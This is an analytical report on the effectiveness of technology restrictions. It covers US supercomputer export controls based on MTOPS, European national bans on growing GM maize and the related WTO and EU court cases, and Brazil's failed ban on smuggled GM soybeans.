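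The method gives a range for the limit. The bottom is the speed of the fastest computers that the government can no longer control, since a lower limit would burden exporters and stop hardly anyone. The top is the lowest speed that an important military application needs. A higher limit would let buyers run that application without a licence.

Both ends of the range move upwards. The bottom rises as faster models sell in the thousands. The top can rise as military users find new work for faster machines, such as simulations in three dimensions instead of two. A control can therefore last a long time, though it stops covering older applications as the bottom rises. It loses its purpose when no important application remains above the bottom of the range.

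In 1995 the study put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. It also found that many American military applications ran at about 7,000, or at 10,000 and above. The government set the civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 and the limit for tier 2 at 10,000. The potential Indian and Pakistani uses, at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, were already below the range, so by the study's reasoning it was too late for a speed limit to stop them.

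### The dispute over the evidence

The General Accounting Office had two main objections to the study. First, the study provided no data showing that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were available worldwide, or that controlling them would cost too much. It defined a computer as uncontrollable when the difficulty of tracking it exceeded what government and industry were willing to pay, but did not estimate the cost. Second, the study described only American military uses, although it was supposed to assess what countries of concern could do.

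The auditors also reported that no official could document why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study had found anything below 4,000 uncontrollable. Officials said only that they had wanted to be cautious.

The auditors' testimony of September 1998, printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), includes the authors' reply. They maintained that they had enough information for their theoretical argument. They conceded that they had no figures on how many computers of each speed were in use, and that the 4,000 to 5,000 range did not meet their own definition. Goodman said that the American government did not systematically collect data on foreign military uses, and the study had recommended that it should.

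William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the study at the same hearing. He argued that the market had since confirmed the study's predictions. Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated at 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand rated at 5,000 to 10,000.

The auditors' count of exports only partly supports Reinsch. American companies exported 3,967 computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more between January 1996 and September 1997, but only 329 were above 7,000 MTOPS. The study had suggested that machines become hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, so 329 is near the bottom of that range.

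In July 1999 the White House declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable, in a fact sheet that the Bureau of Industry and Security still publishes. The study had forecast that the uncontrollable level would reach 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. It seems to have been right about the direction but early, perhaps by as much as two years.

### American computers on the second-hand market

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as availability. The General Accounting Office found few foreign manufacturers. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3. A German company had made several sales to tier 3, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to the American ones. China's computers probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and both relied on American designs or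 chips. Russia was three to ten years behind the West.

Reinsch thought this was the wrong test because the threat came from American computers that had already left the country. Washington could not track thousands of machines sold freely in Europe and Asia. His staff had searched the web and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The test also required foreign supply in large quantities, but a weapons programme might need only four or five machines, perhaps ten.

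Both arguments have some force. The United States and its allies still had a chokepoint in new high-end machines because of the lack of foreign manufacturers, but it did little to restrict older ones, which could be bought second-hand.

According to Johnston, critics of the controls most often cited the case of India. Cray applied in 1990 for a licence to sell India a supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had its own supercomputer, which it marketed in competition with Cray. Its PARAM machines, in production by the end of 1992 or soon after, used transputers, British chips designed to be linked into larger systems.

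Business groups called the episode a horror story. Supporters of controls replied that the delay had slowed India's covert work on nuclear weapons, and that Cray could not have lost the sale to a foreign competitor because no other country was offering an equivalent machine. Their reply has some merit, since delaying a purchase can be useful even if the buyer eventually builds its own machine.

### The machines in weapons laboratories

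In 1996 the US government refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell supercomputers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained several from Silicon Graphics, another American company, without a licence. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Press reports put their performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, over twice the limit for a military buyer.

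The head of Silicon Graphics blamed the company's naivety, saying the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. But the laboratory described its weapons work on its website, and a Commerce Department directory for exporters listed it as a weapons facility. Mikhailov boasted that the machines were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. If that was true, the earlier controls had worked for a long time.

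Arzamas-16 also obtained IBM computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16, while the General Accounting Office counts 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the computers to a civilian centre in the same town.

American officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, China. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence, and the computer went back to the United States in November 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences, supposedly all to civilian buyers.

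Critics blamed the 1996 rules, which had left exporters to judge their own customers. Defenders could answer that a laboratory with money and government support would have obtained machines of this speed anyway. The cases are consistent with both views, but they show that the distinction between civilian and military buyers was weak, because companies often lacked the information to tell them apart and risked losing a sale if they asked too many questions.

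Congress tightened the rules in November 1997 through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, and the government had ten days to demand a licence. Officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to report to Congress and wait six months, during which chips would become about 26 per cent faster.

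The visits were of limited use because an embassy official could confirm that a computer was in the right building but usually not what it was being used for. China allowed no visits until 1998, and by January 2002 the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, though some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

In May 1999, a select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report in which it judged the whole policy more harshly. The committee found that Chinese buyers had evaded the controls, that American officials had not monitored them properly, and that Chinese users were linking slower machines to make faster ones. It wanted the intelligence agencies to assess the threat from these exports every year, which would have supplied some of the evidence missing in 1995. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the defence act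 as partly a response to Cox, but Congress had passed it before the committee existed.

The General Accounting Office had also asked for evidence of illegal upgrades, but government agencies could provide none for computers exported from the United States. In follow-up work, Goodman and Wolcott nevertheless proposed that the government rate each model at the highest speed its owner could reach with upgrades, rather than at its speed when it left the factory. The auditors thought this might make some of the supposedly uncontrollable machines controllable again.

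### What the limits cost the industry

The United States exported about half of the computers it made, and the industry argued that every lost sale reduced its spending on research. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated after the 1993 changes that the remaining controls reduced sales by $640 million and eliminated 12,240 jobs. The Defense Department found the industry's argument persuasive. It needed the best computers, but military orders made up less than a tenth of the manufacturers' business, so it depended on their sales to other customers. According to Reinsch, the Defense Department itself proposed the 1995 policy.

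The new rules freed the most important sales from licensing. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Of the computers exported in the first 21 months, 72 per cent went to tier 1 and only 5.5 per cent, or 220 machines, went to tier 3. When the auditors asked companies whether they had lost a sale because of the 1997 act, none could name one. Even in 2004, only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components went to China.

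Because of the tiers, the restriction put little burden on the industry, which probably helps explain why Congress could keep it for years after the executive branch had lost faith in it.

### When the limits stopped protecting military uses

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in 1998 that controls on the hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military applications, but it was getting harder to find any that strongly satisfied all three premises.

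Drawing on both studies, McLoughlin and Fergusson list the speeds of computers that supported various American military applications. Nuclear blast simulation ran at about 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS and submarine design at 21,000 or more, both below the limit of 28,000 that the government set in August 2000. Three-dimensional simulation for nuclear weapons ran at 46,000 to 76,000, below the January 2001 limit. The most demanding application, processing signals from the long lines of underwater microphones that ships tow, started at 120,000, which the limit passed in 2002.

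By then a buyer in tier 3 could get, without a licence, a computer fast enough to start on everything in the list. The list leaves out any new work military users had found for faster machines, so it understates the case for control in that respect. It also overstates the case, because Americans did not always need the speeds they used. They had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of 958 MTOPS.

The government reportedly raised the limit in 2002 for commercial reasons. Intel had introduced its Itanium chip, which scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored about 190,000. The government appears to have set the new limit to allow exports of that server.

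Experts had mostly given up on MTOPS as a measure by this time. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which had earlier faulted the evidence for loosening the rules, called the control system ineffective. It recommended abandoning MTOPS, as did the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls but that the defence act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions.

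The restriction had stopped working for computers of a few thousand MTOPS by early 1997, when Russian weapons designers had them. It may have lasted longer for the fastest machines, which remained few and depended on their manufacturers. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about as fast as the machines that had required a licence for export to civilian buyers in China in 1996.

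In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in April 2006. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on long numbers, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations use, and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Supporters expected it to make the few computers fast enough to matter easier to track. Critics replied that it only exchanged one measure of speed for another, while the technology kept changing as fast as before. The United States has again used performance thresholds in its controls on AI chips since 2022.

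## European bans on growing genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly instead of by crossing parent plants. The crops that started the European dispute contained a gene inserted from another species. MON 810, a maize from the American company Monsanto, carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce a protein poisonous to the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk.

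A government can restrict a genetically modified (GM) crop in three ways. It can ban farmers from growing it, ban traders from importing the harvest as food or animal feed, or require shops to label food made from it. The European Union requires labels, and most of its members ban the growing of MON 810, a GM maize, but EU livestock farmers depend on imported GM soybeans.

A ban on growing genetically modified crops is meant to stop cultivation within the country, so it fails only if farmers plant them anyway or if courts, voters or trading partners force the government to drop it.

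### The halt on approvals, 1998 to 2004

A company needs EU approval before it can sell a GM crop anywhere in the bloc. Monsanto obtained it for MON 810 in 1998, and approvals then stopped. Several governments opposed further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients through the food chain. They never put the halt into law, and the EU later denied that it had existed.

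The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* says the halt ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM maize. It names the maize as MON 810, apparently by mistake, since MON 810 already had approval; the new product was Bt11, a sweetcorn. According to industry estimates, the halt cost American maize growers about $300 million a year in lost exports.

Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. A safeguard clause in EU law let them do this provisionally if new evidence pointed to a risk.

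### What the WTO panel condemned

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The case is known as *EC–Biotech*, and the American complaint has the number DS291. It turned on the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Under this agreement a country can choose how much risk to accept, but it must base its rule on an assessment of the risk, and it may not keep the rule without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is too thin for an assessment, the country may act provisionally while it looks for more. (A similar requirement in a North American treaty later decided the dispute over Mexico's restrictions on GM corn.)

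The panel reported on 29 September 2006. According to the USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that the EU had caused undue delay by applying a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. It also found undue delay in the approval of 24 of the 27 products in the case. It ruled against all the national bans that the three countries had challenged, because none was based on a proper risk assessment.

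The national bans were hard to defend because the EU's own scientific advisers had already assessed the crops and found them acceptable. Since an assessment was clearly possible, the governments could not rely on the exception for insufficient evidence. The EU's lawyers had to question the conclusions of EU regulators. The lawyers also invoked the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a United Nations treaty that favours caution when the science is uncertain. The WTO panel declined to take the treaty into account because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it.

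On the moratorium, the panel faulted only the delay and rejected the complainants' other claims. It did not decide whether GM crops are safe or object to requiring approval for each crop. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* notes that the EU had to finish processing the applications without undue delay but did not have to approve the products.

When the deadline for compliance passed in January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade. The next month, the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration, and the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending. By December 2010 the EU had authorised 34 GM products since the panel was created, according to the WTO (2010), though the United States complained that it had authorised none since August. Canadian and EU officials still meet regularly to discuss market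 access for these products, most recently in December 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada (2026).

The ruling had much less effect on cultivation. Two years later, Austria, France, Greece, Hungary and Italy still had national bans, according to All About Feed. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Henard, Rehder and Williams, 2012) counted seven countries that banned the planting of GM maize, and a Greenpeace statement republished by the campaign site GMWatch names nine that had banned MON 810 before 2015. The complainants' interests may explain the difference. American, Canadian and Argentine farmers lose sales when Europe refuses their grain, while a ban on planting GM seed mainly hurts seed companies.

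### The 2015 opt-out

Directive (EU) 2015/412, adopted on 11 March 2015, lets governments ban the growing of GM crops without showing that the crops are dangerous. While a crop awaits approval, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the application. According to CMS Law-Now (2015), the government has 45 days to ask and need not give a reason. The request succeeds unless the company objects within 30 days.

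If the company objects, or the crop already has approval, the government can still pass its own ban. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* explains that the government then needs a compelling ground, such as land use, farm policy, socio-economic effects or public policy. A government can justify a ban on these grounds without a scientific argument, whereas earlier bans had failed on the science. The directive also left the import and sale of approved products unaffected, so foreign exporters had little reason to complain.

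Under a transitional rule, governments had until 3 October 2015 to opt out of existing approvals without giving a reason. Nineteen of the 28 members did so for MON 810, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) names them:

- Seventeen excluded their whole territory: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. Germany made an exception for research.
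- Belgium excluded only Wallonia.
- The United Kingdom excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Monsanto did not object to any of the requests. Because the United Kingdom has left the EU, the count is now 18 of 27 members. The other nine are the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden.

At first, the opt-outs did not change what farmers planted. World Grain reported that none of the five countries then growing MON 810 opted out. Eight of the seventeen countries that opted out had not banned it before, but their farmers were not planting it, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops*.

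An Italian farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, planted MON 810 maize despite the ban. The authorities fined him and ordered him to destroy the crop, and he challenged the ban in court. On 5 February 2026, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, upheld both the opt-out procedure and Italy's ban in its *Fidenato* ruling. The court gave much weight to Monsanto's tacit consent and to the fact that Italians could still import and buy products containing the maize. The bans have therefore survived a challenge under EU law partly because they restrict only cultivation.

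### Why the growing bans have lasted

Maize fields are hard to hide, and although the GM maize MON 810 looks like any other maize, an inspector can test a leaf for the inserted gene. Most farmers also buy new maize seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less, so a government can control the supply by watching a few seed companies. Soybeans are harder to police because farmers can replant what they harvest, as many in Brazil did when GM soy was illegal there.

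Few farmers lose much from the bans, because MON 810, the only GM crop that the EU allows anyone to grow, is worth the extra cost only where the corn borer is a serious pest. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain, expected Spanish farmers to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, mostly in the Ebro basin. That was about 95 per cent of the EU total, and Portugal grew the rest, so the total would be about 74,000 hectares. Another of the department's reports, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), gave an earlier total of 102,000 hectares, and even that was only 1 per cent of the EU's maize area.

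Guerrero calls MON 810 obsolete and thinks new GM traits could interest farmers outside the corn borer's range. Slow EU approval therefore helps keep the national bans in place, because farmers seldom campaign for crops they have not been offered.

Buyers are reluctant too. Most Spanish food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them. Romania never banned MON 810, but its farmers stopped planting it in 2015. USDA's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025) for Romania attributes this mainly to the rules on keeping GM maize separate from other maize, certifying it and tracing it. Activists who destroy GM fields have discouraged other growers.

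Henard, Achilles and Williams (2008), in *Biotechnology Annual*, counted seven member states that grew GM crops commercially. The number was five in 2015 and is two now. The last three to stop did so without opting out, so the bans cannot be the main reason Europe grows so little GM maize. The crop is absent where it is illegal, but in most of those countries few farmers would have planted it anyway, so these bans are an easier test than a ban on a crop that farmers badly wanted.

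### Soy for animal feed

Governments that ban the growing of GM maize have never been willing to ban GM soy in animal feed. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the EU bought 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal, the protein-rich residue left after crushing, and 14.5 million tonnes of whole beans, according to UkrAgroConsult's *EU faces long-term risks as US-China soybean battle reshapes global trade*. About 90 per cent of the soy used in the EU is fed to animals. A 2026 report summarised in Agriland's *EU dependency on imported soy is 'structural and severe'* found that the EU grows only 9 per cent of the soy protein it consumes, and that Brazil, Argentina and the United States supply 86 per cent of its soy imports.

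These figures do not separate GM soy from other soy, but farmers in all three countries grow mostly GM varieties. In 2012, Henard and colleagues judged that nearly all of the 32 million tonnes of soy products the EU was importing each year came from GM varieties.

A feed ban would have removed most of this supply, and Europe has no ready replacement. It imports 74 per cent of its high-protein feed, a category that includes soy, rapeseed and other oilseeds, according to the European Commission. The substitutes can also run short. Poor harvests of rapeseed, sunflowers and feed wheat in 2024/25 helped push EU use of soybean meal to its highest level since 2008/09 (eFeedLink, 2026). Meat and dairy farmers would have had to pay much more for scarce non-GM feed while competing with imports from countries without a ban.

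Europe has experienced a feed restriction on a small scale. From 2007 it refused American corn gluten, a by-product used as feed, because shipments might contain traces of GM maize that the EU had not yet approved. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2010 that this trade was still blocked. Feed importers press for quicker approvals because of such delays.

In April 2015 the European Commission proposed letting each member state ban the use of GM food and feed, as they could already ban cultivation. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in October. MEPs worried about the supply of feed and about whether countries could enforce such bans without checks at the EU's internal borders. The Commission has continued to approve imports. In December 2025 it authorised one GM maize for food and feed and renewed the authorisations of three other GM crops, but did not permit their cultivation,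 according to ISAAA's *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops* (2026).

The label rules make this easier politically. Food with GM ingredients needs a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed do not. A shopper who avoids every GM label therefore still consumes most of the soy in an average diet. Agriland cites an estimate that the average EU citizen consumes about 60 kilograms of soy a year, about 55 of them indirectly through animal products.

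In July 2026 the Commission announced a plan to raise the home-grown share of high-protein feed crops from 25 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2035 (Bloomberg News, *EU aims to cut dependency on U.S. soy, oilseed imports*). Even if the plan succeeds, the EU will still import about two thirds of this feed. Agence Europe reports that one proposed remedy is to buy more from Ukraine.

### Research and the BASF move

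The restrictions seem to have harmed European research more than European farming. Until the 1990s the EU was a leader in developing GM plants, according to AgroPages' *USDA report*. Activists then repeatedly destroyed test plots, and many programmes limited themselves to basic research. Notifications of GM field trials across the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and the early 2000s, the years of the moratorium, and have never recovered. In Spain, which is friendlier to GM crops than any other member, Guerrero lists only three notifications for the first nine months of 2025, one each for rice, soybeans and maize.

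The best-known departure came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina. It also stopped developing GM potatoes and other crops meant only for European growers. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. It planned to cut about 140 jobs in Europe, moving some of them to other sites, but kept research centres in Berlin and Ghent.

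This is a clear but partial case of displacement. BASF moved abroad work that it no longer considered worthwhile in Germany. It might have moved some of that work anyway, because its biggest customers for GM seed were in the Americas. Some research on GM crops also stayed in Germany. Rehder (2018), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, reported that Germany had no commercial GM crops but was still home to companies supplying GM seed worldwide. These companies could sell to farmers elsewhere, so a ban on growing the crop at home did not close their market.

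Most of these accounts come from the US Department of Agriculture, and the US government was suing the EU over the same policy. The fall in field trials is harder to dispute, but it does not show how much was due to the bans and how much to vandalism and weak demand.

### The argument over exported costs

Defenders of the bans say a country is entitled to decide what grows on its land. In the WTO case, the EU argued that it was protecting members' right to allow GM products only after carefully assessing the risks, as UNCTAD recounts. The Commission defended the 2015 directive as a response to many citizens' concerns, according to Down To Earth's *New GMO directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue*. Farms and landscapes also differ between regions, so defenders argue that decisions about cultivation are better made locally than for Europe as a whole.

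Critics object that Europe keeps GM crops out of its own countryside but buys them from Brazil and Argentina, where any harm to land and wildlife then occurs. This is inconsistent, but the growing bans moved little production abroad. They apply to maize, whereas most of the imports are soy, which Europe would have to import in large quantities even if its farmers could plant GM varieties. Romania is a partial exception, because its farmers grew GM soybeans until the country joined the EU, and some of them still want to grow them again. The objection also depends on GM crops doing harm where they grow.

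The other version of the complaint concerns poorer countries. The United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research on them. Countries that sell food to Europe have a reason to keep GM crops out of their harvests, much as carmakers have a reason to meet California's exhaust limits. If that kept a useful crop from poor farmers, they were harmed by a European preference they had no vote on. But the United States was arguing as a complainant, and these governments had their own doubts about GM crops, so it is unclear how many of the decisions were due to Europe.

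### Gene-edited plants

Newer techniques can change a plant without adding foreign DNA. Targeted mutagenesis alters the plant's DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts a gene from a plant that breeders could have crossed with it in the ordinary way. The EU calls these methods *new genomic techniques*. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) includes low-gluten wheat among its examples. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made by new methods of mutagenesis fell under the existing GM law.

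That ruling was difficult to enforce. MON 810 contains a DNA sequence that maize does not acquire naturally, so a laboratory can identify it. An edited plant, however, may differ from its parent by a single small change that can also arise by natural mutation or in conventional breeding, so a test that finds the change cannot show how it arose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) accepts this, citing the EU's network of GM testing laboratories.

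A government that wanted to ban gene-edited crops would have to rely on paperwork if tests could not distinguish them from ordinary varieties. It could demand records from domestic breeders, but it could not check grain shipped from a country that keeps no separate records of edited crops. An importer who declared edited grain would lose business to one who did not. Field inspections would not help either, because a farmer could claim that an edited variety was ordinary and a leaf test could not disprove it.

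The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. They divide edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The rules limit the size and number of changes, allowing more changes in plants that carry more copies of their genome. Category 1 plants are exempt from GM law, so a country that has opted out of GM crops cannot use the opt-out to ban them. Category 2 covers edited plants with more complex changes, which remain under GM law, and governments can still ban their cultivation.

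A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON 810, also stay under the old rules. The EU has therefore loosened its restrictions mainly where it could not enforce them, and it has kept them for the kinds of crop that caused the original dispute. This is its first general concession on growing, 28 years after approvals stopped.

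Some controls on category 1 plants remain. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that breeders must have each plant's status confirmed, that a public database will list the varieties, and that seed bags must carry a label. Organic farmers may not use the plants, but they will not lose their organic status over accidental traces. Food made from the plants needs no GM label. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

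The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but does not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the old GM rules while the Commission works out what evidence a breeder must supply to put a plant in category 1.

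## Brazil's soybean ban and Mexico's corn decree

The European bans on growing GM crops have lasted partly because few farmers wanted the one crop available. In southern Brazil, farmers wanted GM soybeans enough to plant smuggled seed, and the government gave up its ban after most of them had broken it. Mexico tried to limit its use of GM corn, which it imported in huge quantities from the United States. It dropped those limits after losing a case under a trade treaty, and then wrote a ban on planting GM corn into its constitution.

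### The court order against GM soy

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean carries a gene that lets it survive glyphosate, a herbicide that kills most other plants, so a farmer can spray a whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds. Brazil's biosafety commission, CTNBio, approved the soybean for commercial planting on 29 September 1998.

The consumer group IDEC and Greenpeace sued at once, objecting mainly that CTNBio had not required a formal environmental impact assessment, which Brazilian law demanded. A court suspended the approval before anyone had legally planted a commercial crop. *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil* (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009) dates the ban to December 1998, while *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a report for the US Congress, dates it to 1999.

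The case then went to three appeal judges in Brasília, who considered it for years. One lifted the ban on 12 August 2003, and the other two restored it on 8 September, according to a University of Wisconsin timeline by Borges (2004).

The court order only barred planting the crop until it had been properly assessed, but many of the order's supporters wanted no GM crops in Brazil at all. According to Schnepf, the Landless Workers' Movement, which represents poor farmers, expected GM crops to favour large farms and give companies like Monsanto control of Brazilian agriculture, but did not object to the crops as such.

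Three southern states also tried to keep GM crops out, until federal courts ruled that the states had no power to do so. In Paraná, the main agribusiness groups supported their state government because they feared losing exports to Europe. Soy growers in Rio Grande do Sul, which borders Argentina, opposed their government because they feared falling behind Argentine and American farmers.

### Why saved soybeans breed true

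Argentina had approved the same soybean in 1996. The soybean's share of Argentine soy land rose from less than 1 per cent in the 1996–97 season to more than 90 per cent, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Monsanto had no patent there, and farmers ignored a law that required certified seed. Schnepf describes a large black market that kept seed cheap, and Brazilians bought from it.

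Farmers did not have to go back for new seed every year because they could replant seed from their own harvest. Soybean flowers usually pollinate themselves, so a plant's offspring get all their genes from one parent. If that parent has two different versions of a gene, on average half its offspring will too, and the other half will have two matching copies. The share of plants with two different versions halves with each generation, falling below 2 per cent after six. Breeders let a soybean variety self-pollinate for several generations before they sell it, so almost every seed they sell grows into a plant like its parent, with the gene for surviving glyphosate, and so does the seed from its harvest. Hybrid maize, by contrast, is a fresh cross between two lines, so its offspring are a mixture.

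Soybeans also multiply quickly. Schnepf assumes that a farmer sows 75 kilograms of seed per hectare and harvests 2.8 tonnes, about 37 times as much. If farmers kept the whole harvest for seed, one hectare could supply 37 hectares the next season, about 1,400 in the second and more than 50,000 in the third. Farmers sold most of their harvest, but a few truckloads of seed were enough to start the spread, and after that the government could not stop it by watching the border or the seed companies.

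The smuggling seems to have begun before the court order. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003), from the government's news agency, reported in March 2003 that some farmers had used GM seed for six years, and Inter Press Service also dates the growth in planting to 1997. If they are right, the first substitute was already available when the ban began. (The review *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* dates illegal planting only from 2000, perhaps because it was rare before then.)

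### How much of the crop was illegal

Nobody had a reliable count of Brazil's GM soy, since growers had good reason to keep quiet. The best official figure comes from the Ministry of Agriculture, which put GM soy at about 6 million of the country's 49 million tonnes in early 2003, or 12 per cent. The US Department of Agriculture estimated 10 to 20 per cent at about the same time, and some traders guessed as high as 30.

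Estimates for Rio Grande do Sul were much higher. Inter Press Service reported that 70 per cent of the soy planted there in one year came from smuggled seed, and Schnepf cites an estimate of 80 per cent for 2003. Agência Brasil's *President of Farsul says that 90% of the next soybean crop will* (2003) reports that the president of the state's farm federation expected GM soy to make up 90 per cent of the next harvest, which he put at 11 million tonnes. He represented farmers who wanted the crop legalised, so he had a reason to make the ban look futile.

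The state figures provide a rough check on the national ones. If 80 per cent of an 11-million-tonne state harvest was GM, the state's GM soy alone would have been about 9 million tonnes, or 18 per cent of the national crop. The ministry's 12 per cent therefore looks somewhat low. To reach 30 per cent, other states would have had to add about 6 million tonnes. Farmers in Paraná, Santa Catarina and Mato Grosso were reportedly using smuggled seed too, but there is little evidence that they used it on that scale. Franke and colleagues nevertheless give 30 per cent of the soy area for 2001. That figure also comes from the US Department of Agriculture, and it is hard to reconcile with the department's own lower estimate two years later.

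### Legalisation one harvest at a time

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva inherited the ban on GM soy when he became president in January 2003. The law called for burning the crop and imprisoning growers for one to three years. Lula's ministers of agriculture and the environment disagreed about GM soy, but both accepted that strict enforcement would badly damage Brazilian farming. Franke and colleagues add that destroying the crop could have led to large claims for compensation.

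China, the world's largest soybean importer, also put pressure on Brazil. Under rules issued in June 2001, it accepted GM soy only if the exporting country had approved it. On 10 January 2003 it rejected Brazil's first application to export GM soy, in part because Brazil did not officially admit to growing any. This made it harder for Brazil to keep its ban while exporting a harvest that contained illegal soy, although China did not ask Brazil to end the ban.

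On 26 March 2003, Brazil's government issued Measure 113, which allowed farmers to sell that year's GM soy crop but did not address further planting. It required strict separation of GM from ordinary soy and labels on shipments with more than 1 per cent GM content. The national farm federation estimated that testing the harvest would cost about $277 million. Schnepf thought traders would probably simply label everything as GM.

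In September, with planting due to begin on 1 October, farmers in Rio Grande do Sul said openly that they would sow GM seed regardless of the law, according to Agência Brasil's *Monsanto says it will charge royalties on transgenetic soybean crop* (2003). On 25 September the vice-president signed a second measure that let farmers plant GM soy until the end of the year, but only with seed they had saved themselves, and only in the state where they had grown it. They could not buy or sell the seed and had to promise in writing not to buy seed of unknown origin in future.

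These terms favoured farmers who had broken the law, because they could now plant GM soy legally, while farmers who had obeyed the ban had no legal way to get the seed. The government presumably wanted to keep GM soy from spreading beyond the farms that already had it. But it had now given in twice in six months, and farmers elsewhere could reasonably expect it to do so again.

A third measure in October 2004 covered the 2004/05 season and became law the following January. The Biosafety Law of 24 March 2005 settled the matter. It strengthened CTNBio and reduced the power of the health and environment agencies to hold up approvals. According to *Soybean genetic engineering in Brazil and South America* (Fuganti-Pagliarini, Molinari and colleagues, 2026), it also confirmed the disputed 1998 decision.

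Supporters of the ban had one strong commercial argument. Brazil was the last large potential source of non-GM soybeans, and buyers in Europe and Japan might have paid extra for them. But by 2003, no premium had appeared that was large enough to offset the lower cost of growing GM soy. The farmers whom Franke and colleagues interviewed in 2009 said they still rarely received a premium.

### What the ban delayed

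The ban may never have worked in Rio Grande do Sul. It seems to have slowed the spread of GM soy more in the rest of the country, since planting grew very quickly once it was legal. GM soy's share of Brazil's soy area reached 66 per cent in 2007, passed 90 per cent by 2014 and was about 99 per cent in 2024. Argentina had gone from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in five years, so the ban probably delayed adoption by most Brazilian farmers by several years.

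Latitude helps explain this. Soybean plants flower in response to the length of the night, and a variety bred for Argentina flowers too early in the tropics. Farmers in Mato Grosso, in central Brazil, needed varieties adapted to lower latitudes. Brazilian breeders could have put the Roundup Ready gene into these varieties, but they could not sell them while the ban lasted. Smugglers could bring in Argentine seed, but they could not easily breed varieties suited to Mato Grosso.

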